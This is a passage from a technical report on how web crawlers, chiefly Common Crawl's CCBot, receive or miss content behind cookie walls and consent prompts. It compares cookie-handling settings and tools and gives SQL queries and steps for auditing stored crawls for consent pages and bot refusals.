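
Common Crawl replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), denying that it goes behind paywalls, logs in to sites or uses "any method designed to evade access restrictions". It also wrote, "We do not scrape paywalled material." The reply dealt at length with publishers' removal requests but did not address paywall scripts that the crawler never runs.

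Reisner's explanation of the mechanism is convincing because it follows from Common Crawl's statements that CCBot executes no JavaScript. If a publisher's server sends subscriber-only text to everyone, CCBot can save that text without evading anything. Common Crawl's denial can be true only if "paywalled" means text that the server withholds. The estimate of millions of articles is less certain, because it is Reisner's own and Common Crawl neither confirmed nor corrected it in its reply.

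The same reasoning applies to a cookie wall that a script enforces. Contrary to the expected bias, Common Crawl may hold much of the journalism behind cookie walls, including articles that a visitor who refused tracking could not have read. On sites with a second paywall, it may also hold subscriber-only articles. If the target population is articles that people can read without paying, subscriber-only articles fall outside it, so the auditor could find too much text from some newspapers and too little from others.

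### European gates and exemptions for bots

A consent script can check a visitor's location in the browser, but the check doesn't affect a crawler that doesn't run the script. Location affects what CCBot receives when the server uses it to decide what to send. A server that gates only European addresses will send the article to a crawler in Virginia and the consent page to a crawler in Frankfurt.

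The browser surveys found about a quarter fewer walls from the United States than from Sweden. Many of the walls in both counts were probably overlays, which would not have stopped CCBot in either country, so CCBot does not necessarily lose a quarter less text than a Swedish crawler would.

Some American news sites have refused European visitors outright since the GDPR took effect, so a crawler in Europe would miss articles that CCBot can collect. A refusal with an error code such as 403 or 451 is easy to recognise, but a notice with a 200 code looks like a successful capture. An auditor who compares a European crawl with Common Crawl should therefore expect location to cause losses in the European crawl too.

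A site may also lift its gate for bots it recognises, for instance to let search engines index its articles. CCBot is easy to recognise because it gives its name in each request. Common Crawl's *CCBot* also explains how site owners can verify the bot's IP addresses by reverse DNS, which looks up the host name for an address.

No published study appears to have tested whether sites exempt CCBot from their cookie walls. The nearest evidence comes from robots.txt files, in which sites specify which paths each crawler may visit. The zeit.de file in Nagel's slides had separate, more permissive rules for Googlebot-News and Applebot, banned Baiduspider, and left CCBot under the general rules. On a larger scale, PADAS Lab's *Different annual statistics of the Common Crawl robots.txt web archives* found that sites favour several Google crawlers in these files and increasingly block CCBot and OpenAI's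 GPTBot.

Robots.txt rules and consent gates are separate mechanisms, but publishers may well favor the same crawlers in both. Googlebot could then receive articles that CCBot does not, so finding a gated article in Google's results is weak evidence that CCBot could read it.

An auditor could request a page under CCBot's name and compare the result with what a browser receives, but this test would detect only exemptions based on the name. A site that verifies IP addresses would detect the false name and might block the request, even if it sends the article to the real CCBot. Stored captures are better evidence because they record what the site sent to CCBot.

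### Other crawlers

Heritrix, the Internet Archive's open-source crawler, also saves raw responses without running a page's scripts. Unlike CCBot, it normally keeps cookies during a crawl, so it should pass a simple cookie test. A consent gate would still block it unless one of its cookies recorded acceptance.

Browser-based crawlers, such as Browsertrix, load each page in a real browser, so they return cookies and run scripts, including those that enforce gates. If such a crawler saves the browser's network traffic, it will still capture an article hidden by an overlay. If it saves only the text of the finished page, it may also capture the prompt, and it will miss the article if the script has deleted it. A browser-based crawler that doesn't accept the prompt can therefore collect less of a gated article than CCBot.

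AI companies' own crawlers are harder to classify. searchVIU's *AI Crawlers & JavaScript Rendering*, a vendor's survey of 23 AI crawlers, found that most process only the HTML. Its table covers JavaScript support, user agents and traffic, but not cookies. One company may also run several crawlers that behave differently, as OpenAI may with GPTBot and ChatGPT-User. Unless a company discloses the cookie, script and location settings of the crawler that collected its training data, an auditor should treat what that crawler received at most server-side gates as unknown.

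The table assumes the crawler neither accepts the prompt nor starts with a consent cookie. "Documented" means a source describes how the crawler handles the mechanism, even if the source's example was not a cookie wall. "Inferred" means the result follows from the crawler's general behaviour. The browser column covers a crawler that saves network traffic, and the last column covers AI companies' crawlers that run no scripts.

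| Gate | CCBot | Heritrix | Browser-based crawler | AI company's crawler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect to a consent host | Redirect and consent page (documented) | Redirect and consent page (inferred) | Redirect and consent page (inferred) | Probably the consent page (inferred) |
| Consent page at the article's address | Consent page in place of the article (inferred) | Consent page in place of the article (inferred) | Consent page in place of the article (inferred) | Consent page in place of the article (inferred) |
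| Redirect loop that tests for a cookie | Redirects only (inferred) | Article (inferred) | Article (inferred) | Depends on its cookie handling (inferred) |
| Overlay on delivered HTML | Article (documented for paywalls) | Article (inferred) | Article, with the overlay's files (inferred) | Article (inferred) |
| Article loaded by script after acceptance | Shell (documented for script-loaded pages) | Shell (inferred) | Shell and prompt (inferred) | Shell (inferred) |
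| Server-side gate or block for European addresses only | Article, if CCBot connects from the United States (inferred) | Depends on its location (inferred) | Depends on its location (inferred) | Depends on its location (inferred) |
| Server-side gate with an exemption for recognised bots | Article, if the site exempts CCBot (inferred) | Article, if the site exempts it (inferred) | Usually the gate, if it looks like an ordinary visitor (inferred) | Article, if the site exempts it (inferred) |

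## Choosing how a crawler handles cookies and consent prompts

CCBot very probably discards cookies and never answers a consent prompt, but other crawler operators can choose differently. Web archivists, who aim to save sites as visitors saw them, have tried most of the alternatives.

| Setting | What it recovers | What it can distort | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard all cookies | Open pages, and articles under overlays | Very little, since every visit looks like the first | None |
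| Keep cookies for the whole crawl | Also sites that test for cookies | Later pages, through choices stored earlier | Very little |
| Delete cookies after a few seconds | Most sites that test for cookies | Fewer of the later pages | Very little |
| Load a consent cookie or a prepared browser profile | Gated articles on the sites prepared | Pages that depend on anything else saved with the consent | Manual work for each site |
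| Click "accept" | Gated articles wherever the click works | Adds advertising and tracking to the page | A browser, and extra seconds per page |
| Click "reject" | Articles on sites with free refusal | Can bring up a wall that was not there before | A browser, and extra seconds per page |
| Hide the prompt | Articles that the site has already sent | Some sites treat it as acceptance, others as refusal | A browser and a filter list |

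### Discarding cookies or keeping them

If a crawler discards cookies, nothing it fetched earlier can affect the next capture, which makes captures easy to compare. But the crawler loses sites that require cookies. Alam, Vargas and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of HTTP Cookie Violations in Web Archives*, warn that such a site may keep redirecting the crawler and become a trap "without any useful content". If a crawler follows five redirects before giving up, 10,000 addresses on such a site could use 60,000 requests without yielding an article.

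An operator can make Heritrix discard cookies by setting "ignoreCookies=true", according to Heritrix's *Configuring Jobs and Profiles*. Heritrix normally keeps cookies, which avoids the trap but lets a cookie set by one page change what the crawler receives from the next.

### How a Twitter cookie changed archived pages

Researchers at Old Dominion University noticed that archived Twitter pages of English-speaking users often had menus and labels in other languages, although the tweets were unchanged. To measure the problem, they collected more than 9,000 archived copies of Barack Obama's timeline from five web archives. ODU WSDL's *Cookies Are Why Your Archived Twitter Page Is Not in English* (2018), a blog post by the same group, reports that 53% of the copies had an English interface, 22% had one in Kannada, a language of southern India, and the other 25% were spread across 45 more languages.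 In the UK Web Archive, only 5% of the copies had an English interface.

The researchers first considered several other explanations. A script might have translated the pages when the archive displayed them, but the translated text was already in the HTML that Twitter's server sent. The crawlers' locations did not explain the language either, since the UK Web Archive was unlikely to be crawling from Karnataka, where people speak Kannada. No one had set Heritrix to request the wrong language, because the stored requests contained no language header. The requests did contain cookies, which the researchers had not expected.

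The cookies changed the language as follows.

1. The crawler fetched a Twitter page. Its HTML contained 47 alternate links, one for each language that Twitter supported, and the crawler added them to its queue.
2. When the crawler reached the Arabic link, which ended in "?lang=ar", Twitter sent an Arabic page and the header "Set-Cookie: lang=ar".
3. The crawler stored this cookie and returned it with every later request to Twitter.
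4. The crawler then requested an ordinary timeline whose address named no language. Twitter read the cookie and sent the timeline in Arabic.
5. This continued until the crawler fetched another language link, which overwrote the cookie. Kannada was last in the list, so its cookie tended to survive longest and affect the most pages.

To test this, the researchers had Heritrix crawl the Arabic version of Twitter's home page and then an ordinary timeline. The WARC file showed that Heritrix sent back the cookie "lang=ar" with the second request, four seconds after the first, and received the timeline in Arabic.

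The history of Twitter's language list also supports the explanation. Bengali was the last link in the list for about a year, until Twitter added Kannada and three other Indian languages in July 2015. The archived copies include many closely spaced Bengali pages from that year, after which most are in Kannada. None of the rejected explanations would predict a switch on that date.

The figures come from one account on one site, and Alam and colleagues did not estimate how many other sites behave this way. CCBot avoids the problem if it returns no cookies, but a corpus built from Heritrix crawls could contain many such pages. A language filter might then discard English tweets because of the Kannada text around them.

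A consent cookie can affect later pages in the same way. Suppose a crawler that keeps cookies accepts a newspaper's prompt on the thousandth page. It captured the first 999 pages as a new visitor and captures the rest as a visitor who has consented. Which articles are in each group depends on the order of the queue and, if the crawl runs on several machines with separate cookies, on which machine fetched each article. An auditor who finds half of a site's articles missing should therefore check the stored requests for cookies before concluding that the site gates only some articles.

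### Why the Vary header gave no warning

When an HTTP server's response depends on a request header, the server is supposed to name that header in a response header called Vary. "Vary: Cookie" would have indicated to a cache or an archivist that the same address could yield different pages for clients with different cookies. Twitter chose the language partly by cookie but did not send this header.

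An auditor can't take a missing "Vary: Cookie" header as evidence that a site treats all visitors alike. Even a correct header helps only a little, because it doesn't identify which cookie changes the text. Sites name their cookies as they like, and most cookies don't affect the text.

Cookies also cause problems when archives display pages, because the software generally picks a capture by address and date and ignores the cookies that the crawler sent. ODU WSDL's *Cookie Violations Cause Archived Twitter Pages to Simultaneously Replay in Multiple Languages* (2019) describes a timeline with a Portuguese template, an English list of trends and an Urdu notice about new tweets. The archive had assembled it from separate captures, and the combination had probably never appeared on the live site. Dataset builders who extract text directly from WARC responses avoid this mixing, but an auditor who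 looks up the page in an archive's public viewer may see something that no crawler received. The viewers may show the original response headers, but Alam, who wrote the post, knew of none that showed the request headers, so the auditor needs the WARC file to check the cookies.

### Short cookie lifetimes

Alam and colleagues propose that crawlers delete cookies soon after receiving them, whatever expiry date the server sets. The crawler could then return a cookie during a redirect test but would not send it hours later. The 2018 post suggests a limit of a few seconds. It also suggests splitting a site's addresses among many small, isolated sessions, so that a cookie set in one session can't affect the others.

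The time limit would be hard to choose. In the Heritrix test, the Arabic cookie was only four seconds old when it changed the second page, so a five-second limit would not have prevented the error. A two-second limit would have prevented it, but a crawler that pauses for longer than that between requests to the same site could then fail a cookie test. A safer variant would have the crawler return the cookie while following redirects from one address and then delete it. The researchers do not test this variant or any of their own proposals.

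Short cookie lifetimes also cause problems with consent, because a crawler that accepts a prompt and then deletes the cookie will be shown the prompt again on the next article. To prevent this, the operator would have to exempt the consent cookie from deletion, which means finding out its name on each site.

### Supplying consent in advance

An operator can also give the crawler the consent cookie before its first request. *Dismissing cookie modals*, a guide from the open-source crawling library Crawlee, describes how to accept the prompt once in an ordinary browser, find the resulting cookie in the developer tools, and set the crawler to send it.

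Crawlee ranks this method as requiring the least work, because the crawler has nothing to load or click. It also works in crawlers that send plain HTTP requests, so it is probably their most practical way past a server-side gate. Heritrix can load cookies from a file and save them to one, according to Internet Archive's *Package org.archive.modules.fetcher* (2021).

The main drawback is the manual work. If finding and testing a cookie took five minutes per site, 800 sites would take about 67 hours. Sites can also change their cookies without notice, and according to Crawlee the only symptom is that the banner returns. A plain HTTP crawler doesn't display pages, so its operator would have to look for consent pages in the captures.

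Browsertrix, the browser-based crawler made by the web-archiving organisation Webrecorder, lets an operator open sites in an embedded browser, answer their prompts, and save the resulting browser state as a profile for later crawls. Walsh, Wilkinson and Kreymer (2024), all members of Webrecorder, list accepting cookie pop-ups and logging in to sites among the most common uses of profiles in *High Fidelity Web Archiving of News Sites and New Media with Browsertrix*.

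When Browsertrix saves a profile, it gives every cookie a lifetime of seven days by default. Webrecorder added this rule to stop session cookies, which normally disappear when the browser closes, from expiring before the crawl. Alam and colleagues recommend the opposite. Twitter's language cookie was a session cookie, so a profile saved after a visit to the Arabic page would have kept Twitter in Arabic for a week. An operator should therefore start from an empty profile, visit only the sites that need consent, and check the language before saving.

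Seven days can also be too short. Webrecorder's crawl of the Vice website took 7.5 days, so consent saved just before such a crawl could expire during it unless the site renewed the cookie. Restarts are another risk. In the forum thread *Restarting the browser or clearing cookies every N page loads*, a user reported that a crawl of about 70,000 pages began to time out after roughly 12,000, and suspected a cookie. A reply explained that the full Browsertrix service can restart the crawler after a set time or amount of data, which also clears the cookies. A restart would presumably also remove any consent the crawler had obtained by clicking during the crawl.

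### Clicking "accept"

A crawler that runs a browser can also answer prompts as they appear. The best-documented tool for this is Priv-Accept, which Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2022) built for *The Internet with Privacy Policies*. It opens a site in Chrome with no stored cookies, waits five seconds after the page loads, and compares the text of each page element with a list of 258 phrases that sites use on their accept buttons. If an element's whole text matches a phrase, Priv-Accept clicks the element. It also follows redirects, so it can handle prompts on separate consent pages.

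The researchers compiled the phrases by hand from sites popular in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. "Ok" was the most common, and the top ten phrases covered half the sites. More than 80 phrases appeared on only one site each, including a German button that means "Select all, keep reading and support our work". A list like this needs regular updates and will miss prompts in languages it does not cover.

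Jha and colleagues report that Priv-Accept gets past about 90% of consent banners, a rate they reached by adding 36 phrases from test sites where it had first failed. On its first attempt at 1,000 randomly chosen sites, the tool accepted a prompt on 552. Between 26% and 30% of the sites had no banner, depending on the country, so it succeeded on about 75% to 79% of those that did. An operator using it on new sites should expect something closer to the first-attempt rate, at least until someone extends the phrase list.

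Priv-Accept still did much better than Consent-O-Matic, a browser extension that recognises particular brands of consent software. On popular sites with a banner, Consent-O-Matic accepted fewer than 35% of prompts overall, and only 17% in Italy and 20% in the United Kingdom. Consent-O-Matic had rules for 35 brands at the time. A newer rule set, DuckDuckGo's autoconsent, covers more than 300 according to Crawlee, so Priv-Accept's phrase matching may have lost some of its advantage.

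In April 2021 the researchers ran Priv-Accept on 12,277 popular sites and compared each page before and after accepting the consent prompt. The average number of trackers on a news site's landing page rose from 5.7 to 30.9. They also visited the landing pages of the 100,000 most popular sites worldwide and accepted a prompt on 23% of them. After acceptance, about 9% of those pages downloaded more than twice as many objects, such as scripts and images, and about 5% downloaded at least three times as many. On the 632 sites that added more than 50 outside services, the median loading time rose from 1.35 to 3.38 seconds.

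These results show that consent changes what a browser downloads, but they don't show how much article text a crawler loses without it, because the study measured trackers, page size and speed, not text. An article of 1,000 words takes up only about 6 kilobytes, while the Vice crawl averaged 2.25 megabytes per page, so a change in page size is a poor measure of how much text was gained. Jha and colleagues suggest that the Wayback Machine may miss content that sites withhold until acceptance, but they did not test this. Paired test crawls that save the text before and after acceptance could measure the loss.

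Priv-Accept found and accepted a prompt on 87% of news sites, but many of those prompts were probably ordinary banners above articles that CCBot would have received anyway, so the 87% probably overstates how many news sites withhold articles from CCBot.

### Clicking "reject" or hiding the prompt

Autoconsent clicks through the refusal options, which keeps most tracking cookies out of the crawl. It adds a second or two per page and does nothing on pages that match none of its rules. It suits sites that let visitors refuse cookies for free. On a cookie paywall, refusing leads to a demand for payment, so the crawler gains nothing. Refusing can even be worse than ignoring the prompt, because *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* found walls that looked like ordinary banners until the visitor declined.

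Ad-blocking software can stop the prompt from loading. Crawlee's guide shows how to do this with a public list of known cookie notices, but warns that blocking a prompt doesn't register consent, so sites that require a click remain inaccessible. Jha and colleagues say that hiding a banner has unpredictable effects, since some sites default to accepting cookies and others to refusing them. The operator may then not know which version of the page the crawler saved.

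Hiding the prompt does little for a corpus built from raw HTML, because an overlay doesn't affect the HTML. It mainly helps when the builder extracts text from the rendered page, where the prompt's wording would otherwise mix with the article.

Some crawlers block content by default. Browsertrix, for example, uses the Brave browser, which blocks some ads and trackers, according to Webrecorder's *common options*. An auditor who uses Browsertrix to reproduce what an ordinary visitor sees should turn this blocking off in the browser profile.

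### The cost of a browser at scale

The Vice crawl gives a rough idea of how many browser windows a bulk crawl would need. Webrecorder used 32 windows to capture 1.2 million pages in 7.5 days, or about 5,000 pages per window per day. Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl collected 2.20 billion pages in two weeks. At Webrecorder's rate, that would have taken about 31,000 windows running continuously. Vice's pages were heavy and a faster set-up is surely possible, but the estimate helps explain why bulk crawlers don't use browsers.

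The crawl takes much less time if the operator uses a browser only for sites known to have a gate. With 800 such sites and 1,000 pages from each, the same 32 windows would finish in five days. The plain HTTP crawler could still fetch everything else.

This selective approach would introduce its own bias. The available lists of cookie-wall sites are mostly German, so the extra crawl would recover more German text than French or Italian text, even if the original losses were similar. The operator could reduce this bias by first building a list for each target country, and should either way label the recovered pages so that corpus builders can leave them out.

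### What archives do now

Public guidance from archives mostly mentions cookies only in passing. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's hosted service for libraries and other institutions, offers two crawlers. The standard one is Heritrix with a helper, Umbra, which opens the first page of each starting site as a browser would and can click and scroll. The other, Brozzler, uses a real browser for every page. Archive-It recommends Brozzler for difficult dynamic and multimedia sites but does not mention consent prompts in its comparison. Because Umbra handles only the starting pages, it might answer a consent prompt on a newspaper's home page, but Heritrix could still encounter the prompt on the articles.

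In the support request *"Site requires cookies to be enabled" message*, an archivist named Brigette reported that about ten captured sites displayed only that message. She asked whether the crawl had failed or her own browser settings were to blame. Someone replied that a one-page test with Brozzler appeared to capture the site. The exchange did not establish whether the server had sent the message to Heritrix or a script had produced it when she viewed the archived page. Searching the WARC file for the missing text would have answered her question.

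According to *Software and Processes*, the University of North Texas Libraries use Heritrix for broad crawls and Browsertrix for small, targeted ones. Staff first look through a site by hand and may run a test crawl before the real one. Their published list of crawl settings covers speed, retries and robots.txt but not cookies.

Walsh and colleagues report that Quebec's national library regularly archives the sites of a dozen major newspapers with Browsertrix, using browser profiles to reach paywalled articles. These profiles could also store consent cookies, but some newspapers' bot detection sometimes blocks the crawler, and consent cookies would not prevent that. No national library appears to have published a rule on whether its crawlers accept, refuse or ignore consent prompts.

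Browsertrix's automatic clicking is off by default. When turned on, it clicks only links unless the operator changes the setting, so it would miss an ordinary accept button on a consent prompt. The operator can instead record the click as a custom behaviour, but Webrecorder notes that Browsertrix extracts a page's initial text by default. That text may contain the prompt and lack the article that appeared after the click, so an operator who relies on extracted text should choose the option for final text.

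### Should a program give consent?

Researchers and archivists have built these tools with little public discussion of whether a program should consent at all. Jha and colleagues' ethics section covers server load and advertising. They visited each site only five times in two weeks, opened few internal pages, and did not click on ads, so they concluded that their crawl had not significantly affected the sites' economics.

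That argument is reasonable for a measurement study but weak for a corpus crawl. If 800,000 news pages each contacted 31 trackers, the average for the landing pages, the crawl would contact trackers about 25 million times. Some advertisers might also pay for ads that nobody saw.

Under the GDPR, consent is a choice by the person whose data the site wants to use, so a program's click does not count. The click harms nobody's privacy if the browser contains no personal data, so an operator should use a fresh profile and never a staff member's own. But the site still records a choice that no visitor made. Supplying a consent cookie in advance is harder to defend, because the crawler then sends a record of an answer to a prompt it never received. Common Crawl denies using any method designed to evade access restrictions, and would have difficulty reconciling that with supplying such a cookie.

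The best argument for accepting cookies automatically is that the publisher offers the article to anyone who agrees to tracking, and most readers agree. But the publisher expects to earn money by showing ads to those readers, and a crawler will never buy anything. Agreeing to be tracked also doesn't give a visitor permission to copy the article into a training corpus.

Refusing cookies is the easiest choice to justify when it is free, because the crawler answers the prompt truthfully and the site still provides the page. Hiding a cookie paywall avoids a false record of consent, but the crawler then takes the article without giving the publisher the consent or payment it asked for.

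The purpose of the crawl should determine how it handles consent prompts. An auditor who needs to know what a consenting reader would see can reasonably accept prompts on a small sample, at a low request rate, and log every click. A library with a legal duty to preserve its country's online publications has a stronger claim to the articles than a company that wants them for training. The company should ask the publisher for permission, because consenting to cookies does not settle whether it may use the articles.

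## Finding consent pages and missing content in a stored crawl

Most auditors receive a crawl after someone else has chosen its cookie settings. They can't change what the crawler collected, but the stored responses show what each site sent. Common Crawl also publishes indexes of its captures, so an auditor can find the relevant responses without downloading the whole crawl. With a list of cookie-wall sites to start from, the audit can go in this order:

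1. Look up each site in the Host Index and note how many requests succeeded, redirected or failed.
2. List the site's captures in the URL Index, and group them by redirect target and by content.
3. Read examples of the unsuccessful responses, to tell consent redirects from bot blocks and ordinary errors.
4. Read a random sample of the successful responses, because a consent page can arrive with a 200 status code.
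5. Write rules that recognise the consent pages found so far, and run them on all of the site's captures.
6. Check by hand some of the pages that the rules flagged and some that they did not.

### Looking up hosts and addresses

Common Crawl's *Introducing the Host Index* (2025) describes a dataset with one row for each web host in each crawl. Each row gives the number of responses by status code, details of the crawler's requests for robots.txt, and the percentage of pages in languages other than English. The dataset was then in public testing, and its files take up about 7 gigabytes per crawl.

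A newspaper with thousands of redirects and few successful pages is worth checking, although a redesign can produce the same pattern. When Common Crawl reorganised its own website in 2023, its count of redirected pages rose sharply and took a couple of months to settle. The language percentage is useful for sites that don't publish in English. It should be close to 100% for a German newspaper. CCBot asks for English, so a much lower figure might mean that the site has been sending an English consent page. A consent page in German won't lower the percentage.

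The URL Index has one row per capture. Common Crawl's *URL Index* lists its 30 or so columns, of which an auditor mainly needs these:

| Field | What it holds | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_status` | The HTTP status code | Separates successful pages from redirects and refusals |
| `fetch_redirect` | The address to which a redirect points | Shows whether many articles redirect to one consent host |
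| `content_digest` | A checksum of the content, which is the same for identical pages | Finds one page stored under many addresses |
| `content_languages` | The languages that a detection program found | Finds English pages on a German site |
| `warc_filename`, `warc_record_offset`, `warc_record_length` | The file that holds the response, its position there and its compressed size | Lets the auditor download and read one response |

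The index has separate parts for successful pages (`warc`), redirects and errors (`crawldiagnostics`), and robots.txt files (`robotstxt`). A search of `warc` alone will miss every consent redirect. The sample code in *The April 2026 web, by the numbers* uses DuckDB to query a copy of the index on Hugging Face. It reads only `warc`, so an auditor who adapts it would have to add `crawldiagnostics`. As of September 2025, Common Crawl put the maximum cost of querying one monthly index on Amazon Athena at about $1.50.

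To read a single response, the auditor requests only the bytes that belong to it. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, a guide to a second index that makes it easier to look up one address, gives the example of a record that starts at byte 160,581,106 of its file and is 12,695 bytes long. The request therefore covers bytes 160,581,106 to 160,593,800. Decompressing the result gives the server's headers and the full HTML. For larger batches, Common Crawl's warc2zip tool, released in 2026, turns WARC archives into zipped files that ordinary programs can open.

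Guides written before June 2026 call the URL Index the Columnar Index, but the old queries still work, according to Common Crawl's *The Columnar Index Is Now the URL Index* (2026). Up to the crawl CC-MAIN-2016-30, Common Crawl archived only successful captures (*URL Index Subsets with Fewer than 900 Partitions per Crawl*), so consent redirects left no record. The redirect field dates from the November 2019 crawl (*November 2019 crawl archive now available*, 2019), and for earlier crawls the auditor has to read the redirect target from the response itself. In one crawl the status field always contains −1, an error recorded in Common Crawl's *Missing fetch_status fields*. It is worth reading a crawl's errata before concluding anything from an empty result.

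### Grouping by redirect and by digest

This query counts one newspaper's captures by status code and redirect target. The newspaper is invented, and the crawl label is for July 2026.

```sql
SELECT url_host_name,
       fetch_status,
       regexp_extract(fetch_redirect,
         '^(?:[a-z]+:)?//([^/?#]+)', 1) AS target_host,
       COUNT(*) AS captures,
       COUNT(DISTINCT url) AS addresses
FROM ccindex.ccindex
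WHERE crawl = 'CC-MAIN-2026-30'
  AND subset IN ('warc', 'crawldiagnostics')
  AND url_host_tld = 'example'
  AND url_host_registered_domain = 'zeitung.example'
GROUP BY 1, 2, 3
ORDER BY addresses DESC;
```

The third column extracts the host name from the redirect target. Its search pattern also accepts targets that begin with two slashes instead of a protocol, because some crawls store the target exactly as the server wrote it, according to Common Crawl's *Redirect target URL in URL indexes may be a relative URL*. If the column is empty for a redirect, the target is usually another page on the same host.

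The number of captures can be much higher than the number of distinct addresses. In the 2017 thread that Thompson started, Nagel explained that CCBot follows redirects without checking whether it has already fetched the target. A consent page with one fixed address may therefore appear in the index hundreds of times.

If thousands of articles redirect to one host whose name contains "consent" or "privacy", the auditor has probably found a server-side gate, and reading a few of the target pages will confirm it. Some consent hosts may belong to a software supplier and serve many publishers. Searching the whole index for redirects to such a host could reveal walled sites missing from the auditor's list.

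A second query looks for consent pages that the server sent at the articles' own addresses.

```sql
SELECT content_digest,
       COUNT(DISTINCT url) AS addresses,
       MIN(url) AS example_address
FROM ccindex.ccindex
WHERE crawl = 'CC-MAIN-2026-30'
  AND subset = 'warc'
  AND url_host_tld = 'example'
  AND url_host_registered_domain = 'zeitung.example'
GROUP BY content_digest
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT url) >= 10
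ORDER BY addresses DESC;
```

This query covers only successful pages because many redirects have an empty body, which gives them the same digest even when they lead to different places. A digest that recurs under many addresses may still belong to an error page, a login page or the home page rather than a consent page, so the auditor has to open one copy to check.

The absence of a repeated digest is weak evidence that a crawl contains no repeated consent page, because a time stamp or the requested address in the page is enough to change the checksum. For example, Common Crawl's guide lists two captures of the same help page, made two days apart, whose compressed records differ by 20 bytes and whose digests are completely different.

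Near-identical pages require a looser comparison. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) compared pages by their three-word sequences, dividing the number of sequences that two pages share by the number that occur in either. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0. Zhang requested two made-up addresses from each of about 1,500 sites. Of the sites that answered the first request, 13.1% returned a 200 code even though the page did not exist. Zhang could compare 170 of these responses with the same site's second response, and 133 scored at least 0.8. Consent pages from one template should score about as high, whereas two articles from the same newspaper would normally score lower because they share only menus and footers. Comparing 20 or 30 successful captures from a host this way takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the language.

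### What the refusal study found

The reason for a redirect is usually clear from its target, but finding the reason for an error code requires reading the response. In the June 2026 crawl, the unsuccessful responses took up 2.58 tebibytes compressed, compared with 82.68 tebibytes for the main WARC files (Foppiano, 2026), so a program could feasibly read all of them.

Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025), in *Web Crawl Refusals*, searched for messages telling visitors they had been refused access in CC-MAIN-2023-50, which Common Crawl compiled in November and December 2023. They left out sites whose robots.txt files disallowed CCBot and extracted the text of responses with status codes other than 200. Earlier studies had instead relied on status codes or on one company's error pages, as Ansar (2024) notes in the master's thesis behind the paper. The researchers began with keywords, turned these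 into loose regular expressions (search patterns for text), and refined them until they matched refusals but not general error pages. They labelled each of the final 147 expressions by hand with the type of refusal (such as a block or a challenge), the reason given, and the product or platform responsible.

At least 1.68% of sites in the crawl, or about 800,000, explicitly refused CCBot, according to *Web Crawl Refusals* (2025). The true share may be higher because the expressions used to detect refusals can't catch wording that the researchers never came across.

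The refusals came with 31 different status codes, most commonly 403 (Forbidden), 406 (Not Acceptable), 429 (Too Many Requests) and 430. A server is supposed to send 406 when it can't supply a format that the client accepts, and 430 has no official meaning, although the shop platform Shopify uses it. An auditor who counts only 403 responses will miss some refusals.

ModSecurity, firewall software for web servers, produced the refusals on 70% of the domains that refused CCBot, and 92% of those domains were on servers of Newfold Digital, a hosting group that blocks CCBot by name. These Newfold sites therefore made up about 64% of all refusing sites, or more than half a million. Without them, about 0.6% of sites would have refused CCBot.

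A group of missing sites may share a hosting company and have no consent prompts. The auditor can check for a shared host using the WARC record, which gives the IP address of the server that responded. If the missing sites are all on one company's network and return the same firewall message, cookie walls are an unlikely explanation.

About 80% of the refusing sites refused every request from CCBot. The abstract also reports that most blocks resolved within an hour, which presumably refers to the sites that sometimes let CCBot in. Refusals with codes 405 and 406 tended to last. Among the temporary refusals, those with code 430 cleared fastest, and those with 403 took longer. Code 429 is meant for temporary limits on a client that sends too many requests, yet 40% of the sites that refused CCBot with this code did so permanently.

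A consent gate should treat every request without cookies the same way, but most of the bot blocks did too, so a consistent response is of limited help in telling them apart. A change in response is more informative. If a site sent CCBot full articles for an hour and then began to refuse it, rate limiting is more likely than a consent gate. The auditor can use the capture times in the index to put the responses in order.

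The 1.68% figure can't be used as an estimate of how common cookie walls are, or as an upper limit, because Ansar and colleagues did not examine responses with a 200 code, which a consent page served at an article's address would return. Also, a redirect to a consent host usually contains no refusal message that their expressions could match.

The figure is also three years old, and blocking has become more common since. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that 1,522 sites, 32% of those tested, denied access to at least one of eight AI crawler identities. The two studies cover different sets of sites, so the difference between 1.68% and 32% does not measure growth. Of the denials, 82% were 403 responses and 3.9% were 402 (Payment Required) responses. Another 7% were timeouts, which an auditor will miss by reading only stored responses.

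### "Please enable cookies"

A simple keyword search for cookie prompts would wrongly match one refusal that Ansar and colleagues use as an example. It came from artbattle.com, which uses Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for many websites. The extracted text begins "please enable cookies. sorry, you have been blocked". It then says that the site uses a security service against online attacks and that something the visitor did triggered it, possibly a certain word, a database command or malformed data. It ends with a reference number and the visitor's IP address.

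This text doesn't offer a choice about tracking or suggest that accepting cookies would open the page, since the service has already blocked the visitor. The sentence about cookies is probably a standard part of Cloudflare's template. Ansar and colleagues' expression matches only the sentence about the security service, and they labelled the response as a security block by Cloudflare.

A rule for detecting consent pages should look for the choice that the page offers. Typical signs are an accept button, a mention of advertising partners, or an offer to subscribe instead. Words such as "blocked" and "security service", or a Cloudflare reference number, should rule a page out even if it mentions cookies. A page that only tells visitors to turn on cookies in their browser belongs in a third category, because it may come from a test of whether the browser accepts cookies.

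### Sampling the successful responses

A 200 code is weak evidence that a capture holds what CCBot requested. In the July 2026 crawl, Common Crawl requested about 6.6 million addresses where a site might offer llms.txt, a text file intended for AI tools. According to Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, 19.6% of the requests returned a 200 code, but only 45.6% of those responses contained text. The others included HTML pages, robots.txt files and JSON data.

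Zhang's study is the best available evidence of how often a crawler like CCBot receives a consent page with a 200 code. In October 2026, Zhang fetched pages from popular sites, from links in llms.txt files and from sources cited in a question-answering dataset. The client sent plain HTTP requests, ran no scripts and carried no cookies from one site to another, although unlike CCBot it identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. A language model sorted the 4,560 successful responses by content, including some responses to requests for made-up addresses.

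| Content of the response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The page's main content | 3,575 | 78.4% |
| Page shell without the content | 354 | 7.8% |
| Error page or a different page | 341 | 7.5% |
| Bot check or captcha | 159 | 3.5% |
| Block page | 83 | 1.8% |
| Parked domain or placeholder | 27 | 0.6% |
| Consent wall | 21 | 0.5% |

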